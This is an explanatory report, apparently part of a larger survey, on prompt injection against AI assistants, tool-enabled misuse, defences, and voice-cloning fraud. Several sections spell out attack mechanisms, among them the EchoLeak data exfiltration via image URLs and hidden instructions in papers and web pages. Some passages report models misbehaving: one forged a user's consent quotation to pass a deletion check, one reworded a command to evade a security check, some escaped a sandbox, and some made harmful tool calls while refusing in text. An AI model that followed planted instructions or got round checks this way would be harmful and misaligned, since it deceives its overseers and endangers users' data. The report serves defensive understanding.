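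*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four somewhat newer models on 100 clips of surgical video and found them still vulnerable. When misleading text stayed on screen for the whole clip, accuracy fell from 80 to 50 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, and from 65 to 24 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini-high. Text that appeared only briefly did less damage, lowering Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy to a little over 70 percent.

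In a further test, the text on screen stated a false finding. When it reported bleeding, the open-weight model Qwen 2.5-VL correctly judged only 3 percent of the clips without bleeding, down from 70 percent. A defence that looks only for commands could miss such an attack, because the text gives the model false information rather than an instruction.

### Manuscripts, court filings and other people's assistants

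Some authors have hidden instructions for AI reviewers in real papers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (July 2025) lists 18 examples on arXiv, a site where researchers post work before formal review. The hidden text in ten papers told any AI reviewer to write a positive review, in three it said to recommend acceptance, and in two it said to do both. In the other three, it gave a detailed outline of the desired review. The text was often white or microscopic, according to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026).

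These authors were misusing a model that somebody else was operating. The reviewer who uploads the paper may be breaking a journal's rules by delegating the work, but isn't trying to favour the author. The main victims are the journal and researchers with competing papers.

The 18 papers show that people attempted to influence reviews, but not that any review changed. Experiments suggest that such attempts can work. *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It* (2025) summarises one study of 26 rejected conference papers and four commercial models, in which carefully written hidden prompts reliably changed the tone of the review. In another study, simple white text sometimes produced perfect acceptance scores, though many of the models leaned toward acceptance anyway. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* notes that some models are far more resistant than others. It also cites a study in which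 rewriting papers without changing their science raised AI review scores by an average of 0.45 points, so an author can influence an AI reviewer without hiding anything.

In August, *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reported on a court document containing a hidden instruction for AI models to favour the person who filed it. Later that month, *Is This Hidden AI Prompt a New Problem for Lawyers?* (LawFuel, 2026) reported that a Connecticut court had sanctioned a litigant who had no lawyer over a hidden AI prompt.

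### EchoLeak: an email that could extract company files

If an assistant can search private files, a hidden instruction can do more than distort an answer. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to an employee's email and documents. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024.

In the attack Reddy and Gujral describe, an outsider sends an employee an ordinary-looking email that contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, the system retrieves the email along with internal documents. Copilot follows the instructions and places confidential details in the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software automatically tries to load the image, which sends the details to the outsider without the employee having to click on anything.

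Microsoft had several safeguards against this. A classifier looked for injected instructions, but the email got past it because it was worded as a business request to a human. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them. The software loaded images only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft service that could fetch content from elsewhere.

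Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published it in June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection extracting data from a commercial AI product, but researchers extracted the data to demonstrate the flaw. The demonstration is strong evidence that outsiders could have stolen files this way, though Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

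Criminals have since tried related methods. Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (October 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found fraudulent emails written to manipulate both the recipient and their AI assistant.

### How often injections succeed in 2026

Most recent tests involve agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Contestants wrote text for an email, file, web page or other outside source that the model would process. To succeed, they usually had to make the model take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final answer.

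About 3 percent of attempts succeeded, from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of successes grew steadily throughout the contest, so the contestants weren't running out of ideas. Unlike most real attackers, they could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not an estimate of how often they happen.

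Gray Swan, which ran the contest, built a benchmark from the most transferable attacks in its contests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports that attackers succeeded 0.1 percent of the time with a single attempt and 1.0 percent of the time with 15. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a success rate of 8.5 percent within 15 attempts on a nearly identical set of attacks, down from 27.0 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

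Neither company gives a separate rate for uploaded documents, but Anthropic breaks down its result by setting. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 4.1 percent of the time when the model operated a computer through screenshots, 0.3 percent in coding and 0.0 percent in other tool use. This might mean instructions in images are harder to resist than instructions in text, but the tasks also differed.

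These figures depend heavily on the attacker's skill. Anthropic also used Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns from earlier attacks, on 40 coding scenarios. One version succeeded in 9 percent of its attempts against Fable 5.1. A stronger version, trained for longer, succeeded in 57 percent of its attempts on the same scenarios. Its success rate was 13 percent when Anthropic switched on detectors that inspect incoming material.

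The stronger version of the attack succeeded only on requests answered by an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's filters for dangerous cybersecurity requests had redirected about 64 percent of the requests to that model. The attack failed on all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A product can therefore be much easier to attack than the model it is named after.

Even a low success rate can mean many victims, because an attacker can send one file to thousands of people at almost no cost. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and 50,000 assistants process the file, the attack will succeed about 50 times. The number could be far higher or lower, since an average of one in 1,000 may combine a few attacks that nearly always work with many that never do.

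### Ranking, marking and separating

Developers can train a model to rank its sources of instruction. The developer's rules come first, then the user's request, and text from files or tools has no authority of its own. In training, the model receives documents with planted instructions and earns a reward for finishing the user's task without following them. OpenAI generates many of these attacks with GPT-Red, a model trained to find them. OpenAI reports that in one test against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human testers.

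This training works better against users than against documents. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 0.05 percent of users' direct attempts to override higher-ranking instructions, but against 3.77 percent of attacks hidden in outside material. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports failure rates of about 0.01 and 0.21 percent, respectively. These are large improvements, but OpenAI measured them using the kind of automated attacker it also uses in training.

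Ranking instructions settles conflicts between them, so it helps less when there is no obvious conflict. The caterer's line of white text changes what the comparison includes without contradicting the secretary's request to compare prices. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

Another defence is to have software put labels around all untrusted outside text, and to tell the model not to follow instructions between them. Reddy and Gujral recommend this for assistants like Copilot. But the labels are also tokens, and the model has to learn to treat them as boundaries. An attacker may try to imitate the closing label, so the software must remove any copies from the document. Labels also show only where text came from, so in Howard's quiz they would have surrounded both the visible questions and the invisible one.

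The strictest approach separates reading from acting. One model plans the work from the user's request and never receives the document. Another reads the document but has no tools, and can return only limited items, such as a date or a price. A hidden instruction can then corrupt those items, but it can't start a new action, such as sending a file to a stranger. This makes the assistant less flexible, because many useful tasks require it to decide what to do next based on a document's contents. Reddy and Gujral mention a similar trade-off at Microsoft, which reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot, at the risk of leaving out relevant information.

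A looser version lets one model do both jobs but checks its actions before they take effect. Anthropic combines such a check with detectors that screen incoming material. In 110 web-browsing scenarios, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2.64 percent of attempts without these safeguards and in none with them. But Anthropic's testers had developed the attacks against an older model and did not adapt them to the new defences.

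Neither separation nor action checks would have helped the secretary or a cancer patient, because in both cases the harm comes from the answer itself. The reading model could still return $4,100 as the second caterer's price. Software can compare a PDF's extracted text with what is visible on the page. This would expose the caterer's line of white text, but it would miss the same sentence printed as an ordinary footnote.

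## Plug-in tools and the step from answering to acting

If an assistant can only write text, a person has to act on what it writes. If it can also send email, run programs or fill in web forms, a harmful request or a hidden instruction can have consequences before anyone reads the answer.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a user types "Find out when the library closes on Friday and tell Sam." The assistant has two tools, web search and email. The software that runs the model has already put each tool's name, purpose and required inputs into the context.

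1. The model writes a short structured request that names the search tool and gives a query about the library's opening hours.
2. The surrounding software passes the query to the search service.
3. The service returns a web page, and the software adds the page's text to the context.
4. The model writes a second structured request, with the email tool's name, Sam's address and a message saying that the library closes at six.
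5. The software sends the message from the user's account and adds a confirmation to the context.
6. The model writes an ordinary reply with no tool request in it, and the loop ends.

The model only ever produces text. The software connects to the mail service with the user's access rights, so the service receives no sign that anyone but the user wrote the message.

A tool is therefore both an input channel and a means of action. A stranger may have written the page that arrives in step 3, and that page can influence what the assistant does in step 5. A long task can repeat this loop hundreds of times while the user sees only the final reply.

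### Work that the user no longer has to do

A chat model without tools can write a program, but the user has to run it, paste back any error message and ask for a correction. With access to a command line, the model can run the program, read the error message and correct the code itself. A fraudster or hacker then needs less time and often less skill.

The clearest measurement comes from fraud. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes an experiment with 7,700 participants. The researchers ran web searches for participants' email addresses, and language models used the results to write each person a tailored phishing email. These emails drew almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. The increase was about the same whether people or language models had written the generic emails, so it came from the personal details, not the quality of the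 model's prose. Personalising an email cost about $0.03. The researchers' own system ran the searches, but a chat model with a search tool could search and write the emails if it didn't refuse.

In cybersecurity, how much difference a tool makes depends on the tool and the model. Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University tested six models in 2025 on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers. Without a special toolkit, no model completed an attack on any network, and only one managed to steal a single file. With the toolkit, which turns a model's general plan into exact commands, models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four more. The networks had no active defences, and the researchers had built some of the toolkit with these scenarios in mind.

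Newer models depend less on such help. One of the ten networks simulated the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax. *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later update reporting that Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the attack in that simulation with standard, freely available tools.

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) reports a smaller gain for GPT-5.2, which already had a command line. Adding specialised tools raised its score on a set of hacking exercises from 54 to 68. On a simulated company network, where success depended more on planning, the model took over two machines with or without the tools.

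None of these cybersecurity studies compares a model with a command line against the same model without tools. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), comes closer to testing the change that matters for misuse, from answering to acting. In an earlier study by their organisation, RAND, people with AI assistance did not do significantly better at hacking challenges, and they almost never solved the harder ones. RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that runs programs itself, with Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 as its models. It solved each one in under an hour. The models had also improved between the two studies, so tools explain only part of the difference.

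### Refusals weaken when tools are available

A chat model can refuse a harmful request by saying no. When it has tools, it must also avoid making the tool call that would carry out the harm, and training on conversations does not reliably teach this.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests under several conditions. In one, the models had no tools. In another, they had tools but were told to answer in words. In a third, they were told to carry out the request with the tools. The table gives the percentage of requests each model refused.

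| Model | No tools | Tools visible, told to answer in words | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 55.1 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 78.7 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 64.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 87.1 | 78.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 85.7 | 67.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 88.9 | 79.4 |

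Refusals fell by an average of 39 percentage points between the first and last columns. About 16 of those points came from making the tools visible, even though the models had instructions to reply in words. A system prompt that encouraged tool use had little effect when the models had no tools.

Rodríguez and colleagues could still read the harmfulness of a request from the models' internal states when tools were present, but the models needed a much stronger signal of harm before they refused. Part of the measured gap may come from the scoring. A classifier judged the conversational answers, whereas with tools the researchers checked whether the model had called the relevant function, even though such a call might not have done any harm.

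*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) also found that the internal refusal signal was weaker in four of five models when they were choosing an action. Restoring the signal stopped fewer than half of the unsafe calls in four of the five models, so a weak signal can't be the whole explanation.

A model can even refuse a request in its written answer and make the tool call anyway. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), GPT-5.2 did so in 211 of its 266 text refusals, or 79 percent, when its instructions encouraged tool use. All six models in the study did much better when their instructions stressed safety, but 219 such cases remained. A tester who read only the written answers would have counted all of these cases as successful refusals.

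The language of a request also affects whether models call a tool. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports that, in English, eight models called a web-retrieval tool for 62 percent of harmful requests and 97 percent of harmless ones. In Igbo, a language spoken mainly in Nigeria, the figures were 92 and 94 percent, so the models barely distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. However, a model can still refuse to give a harmful answer after fetching a page.

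Commercial models do better, but they don't refuse every malicious request. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 without the extra safeguards it adds in its products. The model refused 90 percent of malicious requests when working as a coding agent and 86 percent of malicious tasks when operating a computer. It refused nearly all harmful requests about elections in ordinary conversation, but those were different requests, so the gap only suggests that the model refuses less reliably when it acts than when it answers.

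### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Tools also give outsiders more to gain from misleading an assistant. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three abilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to content an attacker can control, and a way to send information out.

Suppose a teacher's AI assistant can open a folder that contains next week's quiz answers, read web pages and send email. A pupil publishes a page about volcanoes with a hidden instruction for any AI assistant to email the quiz answers to the pupil. The teacher asks for a summary of five pages about volcanoes, including the pupil's. If the model follows the hidden instruction, it opens the folder, emails the answers and still gives the teacher a good summary.

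If the teacher disconnects the folder, the hidden line can still make the assistant send an email from the teacher's account, but the assistant has no quiz answers to put in it.

The teacher could instead keep the folder and limit the assistant to a published textbook, so the hidden line never reaches the model. Other people's text could still reach it through incoming email or a shared folder that pupils can add files to.

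The assistant can still leak information after email is disconnected. To open a web page, it sends the page's address to the site that hosts it, and that address can contain the information. The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot used an image address this way. The teacher would also have to restrict which sites the assistant can contact.

Web browsing can thus both expose the model to untrusted content and give it a way to send data out. A user who connects a mailbox one month and a browser the next may not notice that the combination is dangerous, because neither tool is especially dangerous by itself.

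The three abilities don't have to be present in the same session. Some assistants keep notes in memory files for later use. In July 2026, researchers at the University of Washington's Security and Privacy Research Lab found that instructions planted in these files could compromise later sessions as well as the current one. An assistant could pick up a hidden instruction when it has no private data and follow it days later, in a session where it does.

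Security researchers have demonstrated the full combination in real products. Willison describes an attack by the company PromptArmor on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. A web page disguised as a technical guide contained instructions in type one pixel high, which led Google's Gemini model to collect passwords and code from the user's project and send them out by visiting a malicious site.

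Browsers with built-in agents combine all three abilities by design, since people use them while signed in to their bank, mail and medical accounts. Ordinary browsers have a rule called the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's contents. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026) examined seven agentic browsers and found that they handled this rule very differently. In the least restrictive, a malicious site could use a successful prompt injection to make the agent steal data from other sites.

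### From ChatGPT plug-ins to connectors

OpenAI introduced plug-ins for ChatGPT in March 2023, which let it use outside services such as travel sites and online shops. Within two months, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that instructions on a web page could make ChatGPT fetch a user's email through one plug-in and send a summary out through another. In March 2024, Salt Security reported more conventional flaws in how plug-ins handled logins. Some could have let an attacker take over a victim's account on a connected service.

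OpenAI retired plug-ins that spring, but the idea returned as connectors, which link an assistant to services such as email, calendars and file stores. Many of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 and OpenAI adopted the following year. A developer can build one MCP connection to a service and use it with many assistants.

MCP also gave attackers another place to put instructions. Each connected service supplies descriptions of its tools, and these enter the context before the model calls any tool. In April 2025, the company Invariant Labs demonstrated that a malicious service could hide instructions in such a description. A month later, the company used a message on a public GitHub project to make an assistant reveal data from the same user's private projects. That attack required no malicious tool, because the GitHub connection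 alone gave the assistant access to private data, messages from strangers and a public place to write.

Researchers continue to find such flaws. In July, Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reported that four teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days.

### Injection rates for agents that browse or operate a computer

An attack's measured success rate can depend greatly on how many attempts are allowed. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through the graphical interface. A single injection attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6 percent without extra safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the rate would have reached about 95 percent by the 15th attempt, so some scenarios must have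 been much harder to attack than others.

The table shows Anthropic's September 2026 results for newer models, without safeguards designed specifically against prompt injection.

| Model | Setting | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with any success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Operating a computer | 200 | 2.50% | 6 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Operating a computer | 200 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |
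| Claude Fable 5.1 | Operating a computer | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Web browsing | 10 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing | 10 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Web browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |

Fable 5.1's rate of 0.07 percent comes from two successful attacks in 2,800 attempts. The two were in different scenarios, so a persistent attacker got through in one of every seven scenarios. Detectors that screen incoming material did not lower the 0.07 percent rate. In the browsing test, 21 of Fable 5.1's 29 failures came from older models that took over some of its requests.

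These figures are much lower than those for earlier browsing agents. In an earlier test, Anthropic let an adaptive attacker make 100 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 in each browsing environment. Of the attacks the model encountered, 8.0 percent succeeded against the model alone and 1.4 percent with improved safeguards. The tests differ too much to show what share of the later improvement came from the models.

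Most other companies' models did much worse on Gray Swan's benchmark. According to Anthropic, attackers allowed 15 attempts succeeded 9.2 percent of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant competitor it lists, and between 24 and 53 percent of the time against most of the others. OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra came close to Gemini's rate.

Rates also go out of date. When Anthropic released Opus 5, The Decoder reported a success rate of 2.0 percent after 15 attempts. Gray Swan then updated the benchmark. Anthropic's September report, which covers nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, gives 4.8 percent for the same model, most likely because of the newer attacks.

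Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, argues that developers have protected browsing better than other settings. None of 140 multi-step browser attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which puts the true success rate below about 2.6 percent with 95 percent confidence. But when the same models worked as coding agents, handwritten malicious instructions in the skill files they loaded succeeded up to 100 percent of the time. Saban attributes the attack success rates of 42 to 98 percent in recent papers largely to software-optimised attack text and the use of older or weaker models.

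Opus 4.6 showed the opposite pattern in Anthropic's tests. The attack that often succeeded when the model operated a computer failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment. Neither setting is reliably safer, because the result depends on which attacks the developer trained against and which ones the tester uses.

### Permission prompts, read-only access and isolation

Software has to carry out every tool request, so it can block any request, whatever the model has written. The simplest limit is read-only access. An assistant that can read a calendar but not change it can't delete appointments, even if it tries to follow a hidden instruction to do so. Read-only access protects much less against theft, because a thief only needs the assistant to read the data and have some way to send it out.

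A permission prompt pauses the loop and asks the user to approve an action. In the quiz example, a prompt showing the email's address and contents would reveal the attack if the teacher read it. But a teacher who has just approved 50 harmless requests has little reason to study the next one. A paper listed by the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab argues that conventional permission models are inadequate for agents. It reports a study of which factors influence people's permission decisions, and describes a system trained to predict those decisions so that software could handle some of the approvals.

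Anthropic has taken a similar approach in Claude Code, whose auto mode uses a classifier to block dangerous tool calls instead of asking the user about each one. Willison notes that auto mode is now the default for several types of subscription. In the browsing test, this classifier and detectors together stopped every attack on Fable 5.1.

Models sometimes get around such checks even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic found this in fewer than 0.01 percent of the Fable 5.1 responses it monitored within the company. In one case, the software required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. This worked because the check accepted the model's own text as proof of consent. A button that only the user can press would not have this weakness. In another case, the model reworded a command so that a malfunctioning security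 check would not recognise it, but auto mode blocked the command.

Running the model's programs in a sandbox limits the damage if everything else fails. A sandbox is a separate environment without access to the user's other files or, in stricter versions, to the internet, so a hidden instruction can affect only what is inside it.

Sandboxes also fail through human error and software flaws. Anthropic disclosed that a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet during cybersecurity tests, although Claude had been told it had no access. According to IT Brief New Zealand, several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic ran its tests without the safeguards it builds into its products, and cybersecurity tests push a model to attack, so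 these cases are weak evidence of how often an ordinary assistant would escape.

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to browser agents, so that an agent working on one site could not use what it had read on another. This would block many thefts but also hinder ordinary tasks, such as copying a flight time from an airline's site into an online calendar.

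## Voice conversation, imitation of voices and fraud

A chat model that accepts speech usually answers in speech too, and developers can now connect such models to telephone lines. Concerns about voice misuse involve three separate questions: whether spoken requests get past refusals, whether the model can imitate a person from a sample of their voice, and whether live speech makes deception more effective. A safeguard against one problem may do nothing about the others. For example, a model that can't copy anyone's voice can still pose as a bank clerk the victim has never met.

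### Spoken requests and refusals

OpenAI's 2024 tests of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, provide a baseline. OpenAI converted the requests in its written safety tests into speech with its own voice generator, then scored transcripts of the spoken answers. The model gave safe answers 95 percent of the time by text and 93 percent by audio. Its scores for willingness to answer harmless requests were also about the same, at 81 percent by text and 82 percent by audio.

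Unsafe answers therefore rose from 5 to 7 percent. This increase could be due to chance, as OpenAI does not report how many requests it used. An appendix to the same system card gives higher scores, 99 percent for text and 100 percent for audio, without explaining the difference. In both sets of figures, the model refused spoken requests about as reliably as typed ones, as one would expect if it represents spoken and typed words similarly.

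Tests with synthetic speech are controlled but unrealistic. OpenAI warned that its tests may miss the effects of intonation, emotion, background noise and several people speaking at once. It tested 27 English voice samples from people in many countries and found no difference in the model's refusals between speakers. But its testers noticed weaker safeguards when the audio was poor, noisy or full of echoes, and when someone interrupted the model in the middle of an answer. OpenAI called these observations anecdotal and gave no rates.

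Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, found a larger gap in two small open models. They turned 1,400 harmful requests into speech in one synthetic voice and counted only the requests that a model had understood. Phi-4-Multimodal gave unsafe answers to about 10 percent of these and Qwen2-Audio to about 11 percent. On a measure of how much less safe a model is with audio than with text, the models scored 22 and 31 percent. The unsafe rates are rough, because the software that judged the answers agreed with human raters only 85 percent of the time.

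Aloufi and colleagues also presented the same requests in different accents and emotional tones, and the safety of the answers varied. The differences were largest between African accents and English or American ones for Phi-4-Multimodal, and between Indian accents and American or Australian ones for Qwen2-Audio. So the way a person speaks can affect whether a model refuses, at least in small models.

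OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes the models that have run ChatGPT's voice feature since July. They process incoming speech while they are talking, and they can pass harder work to OpenAI's other models. OpenAI tested them on synthetic speech designed to probe difficult cases, and also on recordings from real users who had agreed to share their conversations. The table compares GPT-Live-1 with the model it replaced, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score.

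| Category | Real recordings, old model | Real recordings, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic speech, old model | Synthetic speech, GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

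The score for illicit behaviour, the category closest to misuse by the user, improved most on real recordings. The fall in the score for emotional reliance was not statistically significant. But OpenAI built the tests around cases that the old models had handled badly, so almost any replacement would look better on them.

OpenAI also transcribed the real recordings before generating the answers. If GPT-Live-1 received only the transcripts, the test left out tone and noise. OpenAI did not publish results for the same requests in writing, so the scores show progress in speech but not whether speech is now as safe as text.

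### Imitating a voice

GPT-4o can copy a voice from a short clip. To prevent impersonation, OpenAI allowed only preset voices, which it had created with voice actors. It trained the model on examples of answers in whichever voice the system had selected. A separate classifier checked the speech while the model was talking and cut it off if the voice did not match.

OpenAI reports that in its English tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation (a recall of 1.0) and 96 percent of its alarms were correct (a precision of 0.96). Precision in other languages was 0.95.

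Precision depends on how common deviations are in the test. If half the test conversations contained one, a precision of 0.96 would mean false alarms in about 4 percent of the normal conversations. At that rate, nearly all alarms in everyday use would be mistakes, because deviations are rare there. Recall matters more for preventing impersonation, and it was perfect in the test, although OpenAI does not mention any deliberate attempts to fool the classifier.

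The classifier also had to stop unrequested imitation. In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o started speaking in the user's voice, probably because the model continues a sequence that already contains the user's speech, and more speech in that voice is a plausible continuation. OpenAI acknowledged that the model still had this weakness and relied on the classifier to end the conversation when it occurred.

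OpenAI has since loosened the preset-voice rule for developers who build products on its models. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to custom voices. According to OpenAI's instructions, a developer provides a short sample of the voice and a separate consent recording, and can then use a copy of that voice with GPT-Live. Developers have to ask OpenAI's sales team whether they are eligible.

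Microsoft also limits custom voices to approved customers. To copy a person's voice, a customer must provide a recording in which the speaker gives their name, names the company that will use the voice and consents. This should stop a fraudster who has only the victim's voicemail greeting, provided that Microsoft can tell a real recording from a synthetic one.

OpenAI also lets any developer create a voice from a written description, without a sample or a consent recording. A description is unlikely to reproduce the voice of a particular private person, but it could easily produce a convincing voice for a fake bank clerk.

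According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), supported audio from these models has carried a watermark called SynthID since July 31, 2026, and a public tool can detect it. The watermark could help an investigator who has a recording, but it does little to help someone who must decide quickly, during a call, whether to send money.

### How well people detect cloned voices

A cloned voice is useful to a fraudster only if listeners accept it. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested this with 604 listeners and clones of 220 people's voices. They made the clones from only two recordings of each speaker, using ElevenLabs, a commercial service that offered instant cloning for as little as $5 a month.

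One group of 304 listeners compared pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener said "same person" about 80 percent of the time. The typical listener said this every time for two real clips of one speaker, but only 11 percent of the time for different people with similar voices, so listeners weren't accepting every pair.

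The other 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61 percent of the clones and 67 percent of the real voices. Someone who judged phone calls with the same accuracy would accept about four in ten clones and reject a third of genuine callers.

These rates may not apply to a call from a supposed relative. The listeners did not know the speakers, whereas a mother has heard her son's voice for years and might notice small errors. But the second group knew that some clips were fake, while a frightened parent may not consider that the voice could be. Longer clips were somewhat easier to judge, and most clips lasted only a few seconds.

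Other research also finds that people are poor at detecting synthetic voices. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* reports that listeners could not reliably tell clones from real recordings and tended to label clones as human. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training did not help people tell real speech from fake, although their brain responses changed.

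In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 listeners the opening lines of scam calls, read by two men and two ready-made synthetic voices. The listeners were right only 37.5 percent of the time, worse than guessing. Most listeners judged six of the eight synthetic clips to be human and five of the eight human clips to be synthetic. With only four voices, a few oddities in the recordings could have produced this result. But the study does show that the pauses, filler words and emotion the listeners relied on are poor evidence that a caller is human.

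### Scam calls run by AI agents

A scam that uses a cloned voice still needs someone to conduct the conversation. Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, tested whether GPT-4o could do this while operating a web browser. They gave it instructions for five scams and ran each one five times on real websites, with a researcher playing a gullible victim. The model sometimes refused to handle passwords, so they used a standard jailbreak.

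| Scam | Successes in five runs | Browser actions | Call length | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a Gmail login | 3 | 5 | 112 seconds | $0.28 |
| Stealing an Instagram login | 2 | 4 | 77 seconds | $0.19 |
| Transferring cryptocurrency | 2 | 16 | 122 seconds | $0.12 |
| Making a bank transfer | 1 | 26 | 183 seconds | $2.51 |
| Posing as the tax authority to obtain a gift card | 1 | 13 | 86 seconds | $0.17 |

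The agents succeeded in nine of the 25 runs, or 36 percent. The figures for actions, length and cost cover only the successful runs. If failed runs cost as much as successful ones, each successful bank transfer would have cost about $12.50, still far less than a thief could take.

Many of the failures came from misheard usernames and passwords. In the bank scam, the agent also had trouble with the complicated website. Newer models would probably make fewer of both mistakes. But the victim in this experiment was always willing to cooperate, so the 36 percent measures how often the agent could complete the theft after winning someone's trust.

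Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) tested persuasion instead, in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* ("vishing" is phishing by voice). They recruited 240 people to play a secretary at an invented company and gave them a file of public and confidential information. Each participant then received three automated calls, two harmless and one from a caller trying to obtain a password, a social security number or the chief executive's direct number. Participants did not know that the callers were machines.

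In total, 124 participants (52 percent) gave away the secret. The rate was 77 percent among those told only to act professionally, and 33 percent among those warned that the company had already suffered such attacks and told to protect its information. A successful attack cost between $0.50 and $1.16.

The participants were paid volunteers with nothing of their own to lose, and a secretary's role encourages people to be helpful. Real employees would probably be more careful with a real password, though they might also be busier and less alert. Figueiredo and colleagues did not test human callers in the same way, so the study can't show whether the machine was better or worse than an ordinary fraudster.

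Their system was a cascade. Google's software transcribed speech, GPT-4 Turbo handled only text, and one of ElevenLabs' stock voices spoke the replies. A company could not have prevented this attack by removing speech from its chat model, because a fraudster could buy the speech components elsewhere. An end-to-end voice model mainly makes such a system simpler to build and quicker to respond. In August 2025, OpenAI added another convenience for developers by including telephone calling in its voice service, according to its *Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents* (2025).

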